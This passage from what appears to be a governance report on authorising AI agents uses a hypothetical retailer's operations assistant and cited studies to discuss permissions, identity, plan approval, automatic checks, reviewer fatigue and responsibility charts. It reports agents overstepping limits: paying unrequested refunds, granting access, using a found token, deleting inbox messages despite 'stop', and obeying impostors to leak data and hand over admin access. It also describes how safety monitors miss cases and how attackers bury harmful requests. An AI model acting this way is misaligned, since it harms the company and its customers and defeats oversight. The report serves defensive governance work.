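Three of the twelve tools remain, which leaves 27 of the 1,728 possible three-step sequences counted earlier. The assistant could still have found the 360 late orders and the empty warehouse, and written to the customers. It would have had to ask the head of customer service for refunds and the head of purchasing for new machines, and each would have seen the cost before the money went out.

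An agent often ends up with the combined permissions of all its credentials. The in-house team built the assistant by connecting it to three sets of systems, each with a credential that one of the original use cases already had. Each system checks the credential it receives and has no information about the others. The assistant can therefore use all twelve tools, because at least one of its credentials allows each of them. The deliveries manager is allowed to use only five, but can use the other seven by asking the assistant.

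This arrangement can arise without anyone choosing it. South notes that the Model Context Protocol does not fully standardise how a tool's server signs in to the system behind it, so developers often write their own solution, and the easiest is to reuse a credential that already works. The union can also grow by accident. At the software company PocketOS, for example, an agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file.

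One weakness of the intersection rule is that the task is the hardest of its three parts to define. A staff directory can supply the manager's permissions and a register can supply the agent's, but the manager only asked for an end to the complaints, and someone has to turn that request into a list of permitted actions. If the head of customer service had made the same request, the first two parts would have allowed all 300 refunds, because both the person and the agent may pay them. Only a limit attached to the task, such as £5,000 in total, would have prevented the £45,000 in refunds. Such limits belong in a mandate, which records who gave authority for one task, for what purpose, within what limits and until when.

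The principal's permissions can also change during the task. Just after the assistant gave the deliveries manager access to the data-feed application, a check would have shown that the manager was entitled to use it. The intersection rule would have stopped the plan at that step, because the manager could not have granted the access. An IT manager could have, though, so Brackwater should probably forbid an agent from extending its own principal's permissions, whoever the principal is.

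Permission checks also don't cover information already in an agent's memory, because they apply when the agent calls a tool. The assistant already had a note about the stock count in its memory, and that note came from an IT ticket that the deliveries manager had no right to read.

### When the person asking lacks permission

An agent may use its own permissions to carry out a request from someone who lacks them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, a name the programmer Norm Hardy gave it in 1988. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates code, which was allowed to write to a computer's billing records. A user who didn't have that permission told the compiler to write some of its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the file. At Brackwater, a temporary warehouse worker who cannot open customer accounts might ask for a customer's address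 from the assistant, which can open them.

South gives the example of a chief financial officer who has an agent answer questions in a company chat channel. The agent uses the officer's permissions, which include salary data, but most members of the channel are not allowed to see salaries. A safe answer would use only information that every member is allowed to see, and there is no standard way to work out what that is. This rule would also make the agent less useful as the channel grew, because one new member with few permissions would reduce what the agent could tell everyone. It is simpler for the agent to answer sensitive questions privately.

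A company can at least test for the problem. In an IMDA case study, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether an internal agent at City Developments, a Singapore property company, gave each user only the information that user was entitled to. Knovel logged in with seven user accounts and asked about four areas of the business. Brackwater could do the same with one account per department.

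Carrying the requester's permissions along with the request solves the warehouse worker's case, but it would break the refund agent. Customers have no permission to pay themselves refunds, so the agent could never issue one. The principal there is Brackwater, and the customer is only the person asking, as is an employee who has forgotten a password. Such agents need fixed conditions on each action instead. The payment system can check that the order exists, that nobody has refunded it already and that the money goes back to the original card, whatever the customer wrote.

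Both approaches require the software to establish who is asking. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this themselves. Six agents ran continuously for two weeks with email accounts, chat, lasting memory and unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, which in this study means the person who set it up and controlled it, not someone answerable for a use case. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. The paper reports eleven case studies, plus five more in which the agents mostly resisted these attempts.

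The agents treated their owners differently from other people, but not reliably. A researcher used one agent's real mistake to pressure it to leave a chat server. The agent kept agreeing to go for more than an hour, but changed course as soon as its owner told it to stay. Yet the agents also complied with most requests from non-owners, including running commands and transferring files, as long as nothing looked obviously harmful. One gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. Another refused a direct request for a social security number but disclosed it in response to a broader request.

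Identity checks were similarly uneven. An agent rejected an impostor who posed as its owner in an existing conversation, then accepted the same impostor in a new one, where it no longer had its earlier warnings. It then deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative access. The two Claude agents, which had the same owner, received an identical request to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. After they discussed it, the one that had complied said it would stop.

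Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail, and "most requests" is not a rate that applies to other companies. The software was at an early stage and the agents had no restrictions on their tools, so a well-run business system should do better. Newer models may also be harder to fool. However, the paper traces part of the problem to a model's inability to verify who wrote the text it receives. This weakness also underlies prompt injection, and better models may not remove it.

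Brackwater should therefore use software outside the model to identify the requester from a sign-in and enforce the permissions. Telling the assistant to obey only managers would help a little, but it would leave the decision to the assistant, which an impostor could try to deceive.

### Narrowing and withdrawing authority

Agents also pass work to each other. If a supervisor agent hands its own credential to the refund agent, the refund agent can do everything the supervisor can. The supervisor can instead hand over a narrower credential, such as permission to refund one named order, once, up to £150, before five o'clock. If the refund agent passes part of its job to another agent, that agent's permission should be no wider than the refund agent's own. South calls this scope attenuation. The system at the end of the chain should be able to verify every step back to the person who started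 it.

Two kinds of technology can narrow the authority that one agent passes to another. One is OAuth Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, which lets an agent ask a central server for a token with reduced permissions on behalf of the next agent. This keeps control in one place and makes access easier to withdraw, but every handoff takes an extra request. The standard can also record the chain of agents by nesting "act" fields. However, a system may consider only the current actor when deciding access. Earlier actors are listed for information, so the chain is more useful for investigating actions than for restricting them.

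Biscuits and Macaroons are token formats that let the holder make a more restricted copy of a token without contacting a server. They suit networks of agents with no common centre, such as a buyer's agent and the agents it hires from other companies.

Neither method alone controls totals. Suppose the supervisor has a refund budget of £5,000 and makes ten copies of its permission, each with that limit. No copy allows more than the original, but together they allow £50,000. The supervisor has to divide the budget among the copies, or a central record has to track their combined spending. However, a central record removes much of the advantage of making copies offline.

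Even narrow permission can go out of date. A task that starts on Monday may still be running on Wednesday, after the manager who requested it has moved to another department. The remedy is to check authority again before each privileged action, such as a payment or a change to someone's access. South recommends having a gateway intercept the request and a separate service decide whether to permit it. Before each refund, Brackwater's service could check whether the manager still has the right to request it, whether the assistant may still pay it, and whether the task is still open and within its total. These checks add a small delay and another service that can break down, so reading a stock level may not need all of them.

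Without fresh checks, an agent is hard to stop midway, because many systems accept a token until it expires, even if the person who authorised it has changed their mind. If the assistant pays one refund a second, it finishes all 300 in five minutes, well before a one-hour token expires. South suggests limiting the number of uses instead. At £150 per refund, a credential good for 20 refunds would let the assistant pay out at most £3,000 before it needed a new credential.

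Revocation, which means withdrawing a credential before it expires, is harder still along a chain of agents, and South describes the problem as largely unsolved. If the deliveries manager cancels the task, tokens that agents have already copied and passed on may keep working, because nobody has a list of them. The Shared Signals Framework, another OpenID Foundation standard, lets one system notify others almost immediately that access has ended, but only if those systems have adopted it. After a break-in, the company also needs to delete the agent's identity everywhere, because an attacker may be able to use a surviving registration to get new tokens.

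Revoking an agent's access does not undo what it has already done. If Brackwater stopped the assistant after 100 refunds, those customers would have their money but perhaps no email explaining why, and the other 200 would still be waiting. A business owner would have to decide whether to finish the job or recover the money, since the security team can only stop the agent.

### Why fixed scopes fit agents poorly

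An OAuth scope is a label for a kind of access. For example, Microsoft's Mail.Read lets an application read a user's email. Developers choose the scopes in advance, and the user or an administrator agrees to them. This suits a calendar application, which does much the same thing with its access every day. But a scope doesn't specify a purpose and usually doesn't specify a total, so a scope for paying refunds would look the same whether an agent was correcting one mistake or working through 300 late orders.

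OAuth is still adequate for many agents. South finds that it works well when an agent uses several tools inside one organisation while the user is present. The refund, purchasing and IT agents could all use it this way. Difficulties arise with agents like the assistant, which serves many people and may run for days.

OAuth's designers had one user in mind for each token. If 40 managers share the assistant with a single set of scopes, that set must cover whatever any of them might need, so every manager gets access to everyone else's tools. If it holds 40 separate tokens, the software has to keep information it retrieves for one manager from reaching the others and choose the right token for each action, though no single token is right in a shared chat channel.

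Sub-agents, which an agent creates to handle parts of a job, pose a problem because they did not exist when anybody agreed to the scopes. A sub-agent can use its parent's token, but then the log shows only the parent. Alternatively, it can register itself automatically. South warns that open registration of this kind, which the Model Context Protocol has used, creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to any accountable person or organisation.

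IMDA concludes that agents need permissions that change with the context, the risk and the task. One proposal in South's paper is for the user to approve a purpose in plain language, which software then translates into specific permissions for the systems to enforce. But the translation may need a language model, and "Stop the complaints about late deliveries" could reasonably become a list of permissions that includes refunds or one that doesn't. The manager would therefore have to see the list as well as the sentence.

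### Tying an action to a person and a purpose

Common standards for agent identity are unfinished, so IMDA's framework, last updated in June 2026, offers its identity rules as interim good practice. Under these rules, each agent should have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. A central system should issue and track these identities so that the company can find agents it no longer needs. An agent's authority should normally last only for a set time or session, and the agent should not be able to transfer it.

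The same rules link each identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. This is flexible enough for most companies, but it does not guarantee that a log can be traced to a person. If Brackwater linked the refund agent to the supervisor and the supervisor to "operations", an investigator would follow two links and find only a department. Naming a person at the top of every chain would fix this with little extra work.

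In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative whose priorities, according to Shapira and colleagues, include agent identity, authorisation and security. In August, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards as a gap that researchers and standards bodies need to fill. When South's paper came out in October 2025, several of the proposals it discusses were still drafts. South and colleagues warn of fragmentation as vendors build their own incompatible identity systems.

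Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is one of the most developed systems for managing agent identities. It became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* (2026). A company creates agent identities from a template called a blueprint. An agent can act for a signed-in user, on its own authority, or through its own user account, which works much like an employee's. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) advises companies to find out whether they have such agents, who controls them, how they sign in and what they can access.

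Microsoft divides human responsibility between owners and sponsors. An owner is a technical administrator who manages the agent's settings and credentials. A sponsor is a business representative who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. Every agent identity must have a sponsor at creation, but an owner is optional. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) records a September 2026 documentation change clarifying that sponsors can disable or delete an agent but cannot re-enable or restore it. This division is sensible because a worried sponsor can stop an agent without technical help, while restarting it requires someone who can investigate what went wrong.

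Mandatory sponsors improve on registers with no field for an owner, but they do not ensure that the sponsor is the right person. If an employee creates an agent without naming a sponsor, the system may assign the role to that employee automatically. At Brackwater, this could be the engineer who built the assistant, who has no say over refunds or purchasing. If a sponsor leaves the company, the role passes to the sponsor's manager, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. That prevents an empty field, but the manager may never have heard of the agent.

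A sponsor is also responsible for an agent rather than for a particular plan, and the trouble with the assistant came from a plan. Brackwater could name all three use-case owners as sponsors, since the system allows up to 100, and any of them could then disable the assistant. But the sponsor role would not show which of them was responsible for the £45,000, or for the decision to combine refunds with a new supplier.

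Entra's records make it easier to reconstruct who did what. Its tokens can identify both the agent and the user it acts for, and Microsoft lists log fields that show whether an agent was involved and which blueprint it came from. These logs cover sign-ins and changes to identities, so they would show that the assistant had obtained access to the payment system. The payment system would have to record each refund and copy both identities from the token. The tokens also work only within one organisation's part of Microsoft's system, so the new coffee machine supplier could not use them to verify who had placed the order.

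A token with both identities shows who acted and for whom, but not why. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells privacy technology, adds the purpose. In an IMDA case study, it describes an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues the agent a new credential for that cycle only. It specifies:

- which employee records the agent may use
- the government-mandated contribution rates
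- the types of expense claim it may accept, with their limits
- a ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin

Protected hardware checks every action against these terms and blocks anything outside them. It also stores the names, salaries and bank details, while the agent works with reference numbers instead. A tamper-resistant log records each step, including blocked attempts. If a payment goes wrong, the log shows which director issued the credential, the month it covered and the limits that applied.

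This meets most of the intersection rule's requirements. It specifies a named person, one task, a total and an end date, none of which the model can override. It would probably have prevented a loss like Brackwater's, because the ceiling applies to the combined transfer, not to each payment. An agent could still overpay one employee while keeping the total within the margin. Terminal 3 has a commercial interest in the technology, and the case study gives no error rates or number of blocked actions.

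Payroll suits the method unusually well because the director knows the staff, the rates and roughly the total before the month begins. Brackwater could issue a similar credential for routine refunds, with a new ceiling each week. But for the late deliveries, nobody could have filled in the terms until the assistant had worked out its plan.

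## Approving plans and actions while the agent runs

When nobody can set a task's terms in advance, a company can give some of the approval while the task is running. It can do this in four main ways, and most companies combine them.

| Method | What the approver sees | When | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by type of action | One proposed action, if its type needs approval | Just before the action | Totals, and combinations of permitted actions |
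| Approval of a plan | The intended steps and their total cost | Before the first change | Departures from the plan, and details it left out |
| Automatic check on each call | Only the calls that the software refers to a person | Just before the action | Calls that look authorised but are not |
| Trust widened over time | Results of earlier tasks | At intervals | Situations that did not come up in the earlier tasks |

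### Sorting actions by risk

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, sets approval rules by type of action in CodeBuddy, a coding agent its engineers use. According to IMDA's case study, the agent can read files without asking but needs approval to edit them, which expires at the end of the session. Approval for a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer, can be permanent for that command or project. Fetching something from the network also needs approval. Rules for outside tools can allow their use, deny it or require the agent to ask, and each newly connected tool server needs a trust check. CodeBuddy explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language, and can ask again if a new command resembles an approved one but looks riskier.

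Dayos sorted its IT tickets by asking how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It automated 60 per cent of them. For these, the employee who raised the ticket confirms or rejects the agent's proposal, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. Another 30 per cent need an engineer's approval. The agent checks logs and connected systems, then writes a diagnosis and proposed fix for the engineer to sign off. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include production deployments and changes to permissions. Asking whether a person could realistically review each step is especially useful, because it helps a company avoid relying on a check that nobody has time to do.

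The categories can be ambiguous. Dayos automates "access requests" but bars the agent from making "permission modifications". When Brackwater's assistant gave the deliveries manager eight hours of access to the data-feed application, it arguably both fulfilled an access request and modified permissions.

MSD sorts whole agents, rather than single actions, into five levels of agency based on factors such as an agent's permissions, the data it can reach and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle go through an AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to the company's enterprise architecture reviewers, with testing where appropriate. This directs scrutiny to the agents that need it most, but an agent at a high level still performs many trivial actions alongside a few serious ones.

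Sorting actions by type does little to control totals. Even if Brackwater's refunds had needed approval, the 300th request for £150 would have looked the same as the first.

Like other limits, the approval step has to be built into the surrounding software. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and kept going when she told it to stop.

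### Approving the whole plan

A plan lets a reviewer see the combined effect of separate requests. Brackwater's assistant could have listed its plan in three lines: buy 60 machines from a new supplier for £4,800 and send the supplier 60 customers' addresses; change how the data feed counts returns; refund 300 customers a total of £45,000. Anyone reading that would probably have stopped to question the refunds.

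The approver also needs a way to change the plan. IMDA suggests letting people edit it before the agent proceeds, and requiring a written reason for decisions on high-risk actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, offers both a simple confirmation and a "return of control", which lets a person alter the details or add context. If the plan can be edited, the head of customer service could keep the apology and remove the refunds.

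People seem to review plans more critically than individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but 3 per cent of its requests to take individual actions. Some users who rejected plans probably preferred another approach, so the higher rate is better evidence that people pay attention to plans than that they catch errors in them.

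An agent often can't write a useful plan at the start. Brackwater's assistant first had to read the orders, the stock level and the supplier's prices. It could do that with read-only access, present a plan, and get permission to make changes only after the plan was approved. For longer tasks, the software can add more checkpoints. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming only at the end.

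Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Software can reduce this risk by turning the approved plan into a mandate and comparing every later action with it. If Brackwater approved 60 machines from one supplier for £4,800, an order for 80 would go back to the approver. But if the plan only said "correct the stock feed", the approver still couldn't see the effect on returned goods that are fit to resell.

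### Checking each call automatically

Software can also check every call without involving a person. A fixed rule is enough to block refunds over £200. Some products use a second model to check whether an action matches what the user asked for, because that is harder to put into a rule.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such check. Actions that only read information skip it, as do edits to files inside the project, which developers can review and undo. For most other actions, the checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so neither a persuasive argument from the agent nor a hidden instruction on a web page can reach it directly. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. If an action is blocked, the agent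 can look for a safer route, but after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the check blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent went further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code does not authorise overwriting its history, and approving one action does not authorise the next similar one.

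This kind of check might well have stopped Brackwater's first refund, because "stop the complaints about late deliveries" doesn't mention refunds. But if the deliveries manager had then replied that a refund was fine, that reply could have counted as consent to the other 299. The manager was also the wrong person to give consent, so Brackwater would still need a separate check on what the user may authorise.

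Handoffs between agents create a similar gap. A sub-agent receives a supervising agent's instructions where a user's message would normally be, so whatever it does can look authorised. Anthropic adds a check when the task is delegated, because the software can still compare the task with the user's own request at that point.

### Widening trust as a record builds up

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, widened its use of coding agents in stages. In the first phase, which began in October 2025, only its own employees could use them, only on lower-risk systems, and without connections to outside tool servers. During this phase, GovTech built central logging and tested its safeguards against attack. IMDA's 2026 framework describes the second phase as just beginning. This phase extends the agents to developers in other agencies, then to contractors, and adds approved tool servers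 one at a time.

Individual users also come to trust agents with more, but without that preparation. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* summarises an Anthropic study in which people new to Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Still, by August 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions were starting with approvals bypassed.

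Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only show that someone is tired of being asked. Before widening an agent's permissions, a company therefore needs to look at the results of the agent's actions as well as how often people approved them. Even a good record justifies wider permissions only for similar tasks.

### When a step changes another team's system

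The data-feed change affected a system that belongs to the supply systems team. Neither the requester nor any use-case owner was responsible for that system. Brackwater could send the approval request to any of three people, and each would see something different.

The deliveries manager, who made the original request, would see a proposal to stop counting returned goods as stock. It would sound sensible, and the manager, who wants the complaints to stop, could approve it within minutes without knowing that the setting applies to every product. Reid and colleagues point to an old rule of organisational governance that nobody should both initiate and approve a consequential action, and that rule applies here too.

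The nearest use-case owner is the IT service manager, whose tool gave the assistant access. The manager sees a request for eight hours of access for one employee, which is within the limit. They can judge whether the employee should have the access and might notice that the agent wanted it for its own use, but they have no particular knowledge of what the setting does to the website.

The supply systems team knows what the setting does. It could narrow the change to returns marked as faulty, try it on the coffee machine first and keep the old setting in case the change fails. But it doesn't know how many customers are waiting, so it might leave the request in a queue for a week. It would also be blamed for a bad change and get little credit for a good one, so it has a reason to refuse too often.

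The system owner should approve the change, because only that team can judge its effects on everyone else who uses the system. The requester should confirm the purpose and the urgency. The use-case owner decides beforehand whether the agent may propose this kind of change. To avoid becoming a bottleneck, the supply systems team could approve some routine changes in advance, such as correcting the stock count of a single product. Anthropic's automatic check makes a similar distinction, since by default it blocks changes to shared resources that the agent did not create.

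If nobody from the supply systems team is available, the assistant should leave the feed alone. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when the approver is unreachable or no approval policy covers the action. Meanwhile, the assistant could ask the web team to take the coffee machine off sale, which would stop new orders without affecting other products.

### How much a person can review

At two minutes each, 500 requests a day take 16.7 hours to review, more than two people's full working day. Brackwater's plan alone would have generated 604 requests if every change had needed approval: 300 refunds, 300 apologies, a purchase order, an email to the supplier, a grant of access and a new setting. Reviewing them would have taken about 20 hours. A reviewer with only an hour would have had about six seconds for each request.

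Sorting by risk makes the load more manageable. With Dayos's proportions, 500 tickets would produce 150 requests for an engineer, which would take five hours at two minutes each. Reading a diagnosis properly will often take longer than two minutes.

People who receive too many approval requests tend to stop reading them carefully, which is known as approval fatigue. Automation bias is a related tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anthropic measured the combined effect in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using a coding agent. In each session, the experimenters replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

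Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it was making the automatic check the default. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. But fatigue alone doesn't easily explain the low rate early in the session, which suggests that many people never read the requests closely.

Surveys and incident reports support that. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 47.7 per cent said they read the requests carefully, 20.6 per cent said they approved by default and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true figures may be worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action was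 approved automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even a careful reader could have missed the problem.

Clearer requests probably help. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, each described in ordinary language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People asked to approve each action individually blocked 60 per cent of these, much higher than the rate in Anthropic's experiment, though the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

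Yan also tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. It blocked only 40 per cent of the unrequested actions. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was running, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it was asked about. The experiment can't show why, but perhaps people trusted a request more because their own rule had produced it. The result suggests that a company policy consisting mostly of "ask" leaves most of the work to the reviewer.

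More review can even make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a capacity C and then gets tired. After ℓ requests, the chance of catching a dangerous one is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 50, the reviewer catches every dangerous request up to the 50th, but the share caught falls to 60 per cent by the 70th and 20 per cent from the 90th onwards. Turan applied this model to 125 actions that a software guard had scored for risk. When the guard sent all of them to the reviewer, 39 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 72 per cent, the share fell to 22 per cent. An attacker can exploit this weakness by burying one harmful request among many harmless ones.

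This is a simulation, and Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve without fitting it to real people. Anthropic's testers were far from perfect even at the start, so the model overstates how well a fresh reviewer performs. The general conclusion is still plausible: each unnecessary request uses attention that the reviewer may need later for a dangerous one.

### Limits and tests for reviewers

Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum review load for each person, risk level and period. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. There is no standard maximum, so Brackwater would have to find its own by measuring how well its staff detect errors at different loads.

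The override rate, which is how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, is easy to collect but hard to interpret. IMDA notes that a low rate may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping proposals or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. Very short response times from reviewers make the first explanation more likely.

Seeded errors can separate the two. The company adds requests it knows are wrong to the queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. Suppose Brackwater adds 40 false refund requests over a month, for orders that nobody returned, and staff reject 10. The detection rate is 25 per cent, however good the agent is. The payment system must block all 40, whatever the reviewers decide. Seeding is probably the most informative of the proposed measures, though it covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to include. Reid and colleagues suggest also having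 reviewers judge real past cases, first with plenty of time and then under a normal workload.

Other remedies aim to keep reviewers capable. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. Reid and colleagues suggest having people make some decisions without the agent, so that they don't lose the skill, and letting reviewers pause an agent, withdraw its tools or reverse its actions. A reviewer at Brackwater who noticed the pattern at the 20th refund could then stop the remaining 280 instead of rejecting them one at a time.

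### Changes that should reopen an approval

Any approval is based on the agent as it was at the time. IMDA advises organisations to define in advance which changes trigger a new review, including model updates, changes to tools, unusual behaviour and new legal requirements. These four changes should always reopen the approval of an agent that can alter records or spend money.

| Change | Example at Brackwater | What to review again |
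|---|---|---|
| New tool | The assistant gains access to the data-feed application | What the tool makes possible with the existing ones, and who owns the system it changes |
| New model | A new version replaces the one behind all three agents | Tests of each use case, including tasks the old model handled well |
| New data source | The refund agent starts reading suppliers' price lists | Exposure to private data and to text from strangers |
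| New connected agent | A supplier's agent starts answering the purchasing agent's emails | What each agent may ask of the other, and what information passes between them |

IMDA would give small changes to an agent's written instructions a lighter check and reserve a full review for material changes, such as a new model or greater autonomy. That is reasonable for most edits, but Reid and colleagues point out that models can be sensitive to small changes in wording. So Brackwater should at least rerun a few standard tasks after editing the instructions of an agent that pays refunds.

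Under these triggers, all three use-case owners would have reviewed the operations assistant before it went live.

Some changes happen without any decision by the company. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to deal with human customers or suppliers gains another agent whenever a customer or supplier starts using one. Brackwater may not be told when this happens, so it would have to look for signs such as replies that arrive within seconds at any hour.

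A vendor can also change the approval process. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making its automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, though users who had already chosen another default could keep theirs. The check initially remained optional on the Enterprise plan to give administrators time to review it. A company whose risk assessment lists "a developer approves each command" as a safeguard should treat a change like this as a reason to reopen the assessment, even if the new check catches more mistakes than the developer did.

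## Assigning roles with a responsibility chart

When an agent gets a new tool or model, someone has to reopen its approval, and someone has to answer for what it does next. Many companies record these duties in a RACI chart, which has a row for each task, a column for each role, and a letter in each cell for that role's part in the task. A company has to list the tasks before work begins, but Brackwater's operations assistant works out its tasks as it goes.

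### One accountable person per task

RACI charts come from project management, where employees often answer to more than one manager. Stuckenbruck's *The Matrix Organization* describes companies with two chains of command, where an engineer might report both to the head of engineering and to the manager of a bridge project. If a task goes wrong, each manager can reasonably believe the other was in charge of it. A chart establishes beforehand which of them is.

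Smith and Erwin, in *Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)*, a guide for project managers, define the four letters as follows:

- Responsible people do the work. Several people can share an R.
- The accountable person ultimately answers for the work and can approve or veto it.
- Consulted people must give their views before the final decision or action.
- Informed people hear about it afterwards and need not reply.

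The first rule of a responsibility chart is that every row has exactly one A (accountable). Another is that whoever is accountable must also have authority, because a person who couldn't have changed the outcome has little to explain when something goes wrong. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) draws on earlier research to divide accountability into three phases: someone gives an account of what they did, the other party questions it, and a judgement follows, possibly with a sanction.

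The many variants of RACI mostly change the roles. RASCI adds people who support the work, and DACI names a driver who moves a decision along and an approver who makes it. All of them still require a list of activities first. Smith and Erwin tell managers to define a work process and list 10 to 25 of its activities before assigning roles. They also advise against charting a process that will soon change. An agent that plans its own steps may follow a different process for every request.

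A responsibility chart suits an agent whose steps are fixed. *HADA* (2025) includes one for a loan-decision system, covering eight activities, from setting the system's goals to handling ethical concerns. Business managers keep control of strategy, data scientists answer for technical work, and automated services issue the decisions and keep the logs. Every application goes through the same workflow, so the same chart applies each time.

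### Brackwater's chart and the extra row

Brackwater's three use cases fit easily into a chart. The in-house team is marked R (responsible) in each row because it maintains the agents that do the work.

| Task | Head of customer service | Head of purchasing | IT service manager | In-house AI team | System owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund | A | I | | R | C (finance systems team) |
| Order stock | I | A | | R | C (supply systems team) |
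| Grant access to an application | | | A | R | C (security team) |
| Stop the complaints about late deliveries | A? | A? | A? | R | C? (all three teams) |

The last row is the deliveries manager's request. The head of customer service answers for refunds, the head of purchasing for the coffee machines, and the IT service manager for access to the data-feed application, so the row has three As. On a stricter reading it has none, because an A includes veto power and none of the three saw the plan in order to veto it.

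Splitting the request into steps gives most of them a single A, but it leaves out the change to the data feed's settings and the most important decision, which was to pay £45,000 in refunds at all. Each owner could give the directors a good explanation if asked, because the refunds, the order and the access were all within their limits.

The deliveries manager made the request but has no authority over refunds, purchasing or staff access, so making the manager accountable in the chart would break the rule that authority accompanies accountability. The operations director has enough authority, but nobody told the director about the request.

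The C (consulted) doesn't work either. Consultation happens before an action, and people need time to reply. The assistant can finish all 300 refunds in five minutes, probably before anyone in the finance systems team has opened a message about them. If the software makes the assistant wait for an answer, the team can stop the payment by not replying, which is closer to a veto than to consultation. Brackwater could usefully ask the team for its views when setting the agent's limits, but the team would then be advising on a rule rather than on a particular refund. The I (informed) works better, since a daily summary can inform people afterward.

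Even charts designed for agents have these difficulties. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) includes a row for triggering an emergency stop. Three roles, including the chief information security officer, have an R, so someone is more likely to be available. The business owner has a C, but waiting for an opinion could delay the stop. Another row gives two roles an A because both must sign a new policy before it takes effect. A third row makes a piece of software accountable for detecting when agents are stuck waiting for one another. Although software can do this job, it can't answer to the directors if it fails.

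*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) offers a clearer test of who can hold an A. It calls the accountable party a responsibility anchor, meaning a person or organisational role with formal authority to accept or reject the remaining risk. An agent may do the work and be recorded as having done it, but it cannot accept the risk. By this test, the last row of Brackwater's chart has no A, because nobody had the authority to accept the risk of the whole plan.

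### Three ways to repair the chart

Brackwater could add a row for any task that crosses use cases and make the operations director accountable (A) for it. It could instead replace the rows with types of action, such as spending money or sending data outside the company. Or it could list its systems as the rows and give the A for each system to the team behind it. The table applies these fixes to the coffee machine plan.

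| Part of the plan | Row for cross-case work | Chart by type of action | Chart by system |
|---|---|---|---|
| £45,000 in refunds | Operations director | Finance director | Finance systems team |
| £4,800 order from a new supplier | Operations director | Finance director | Supply systems team |
| 60 customers' addresses sent to the supplier | Operations director | Privacy manager | Nobody, until a team takes on email |
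| Access to the data-feed application | Operations director | Head of security | Security team |
| New setting in the data feed | Operations director | Head of IT | Supply systems team |
| The plan as a whole | Operations director | Nobody | Nobody |

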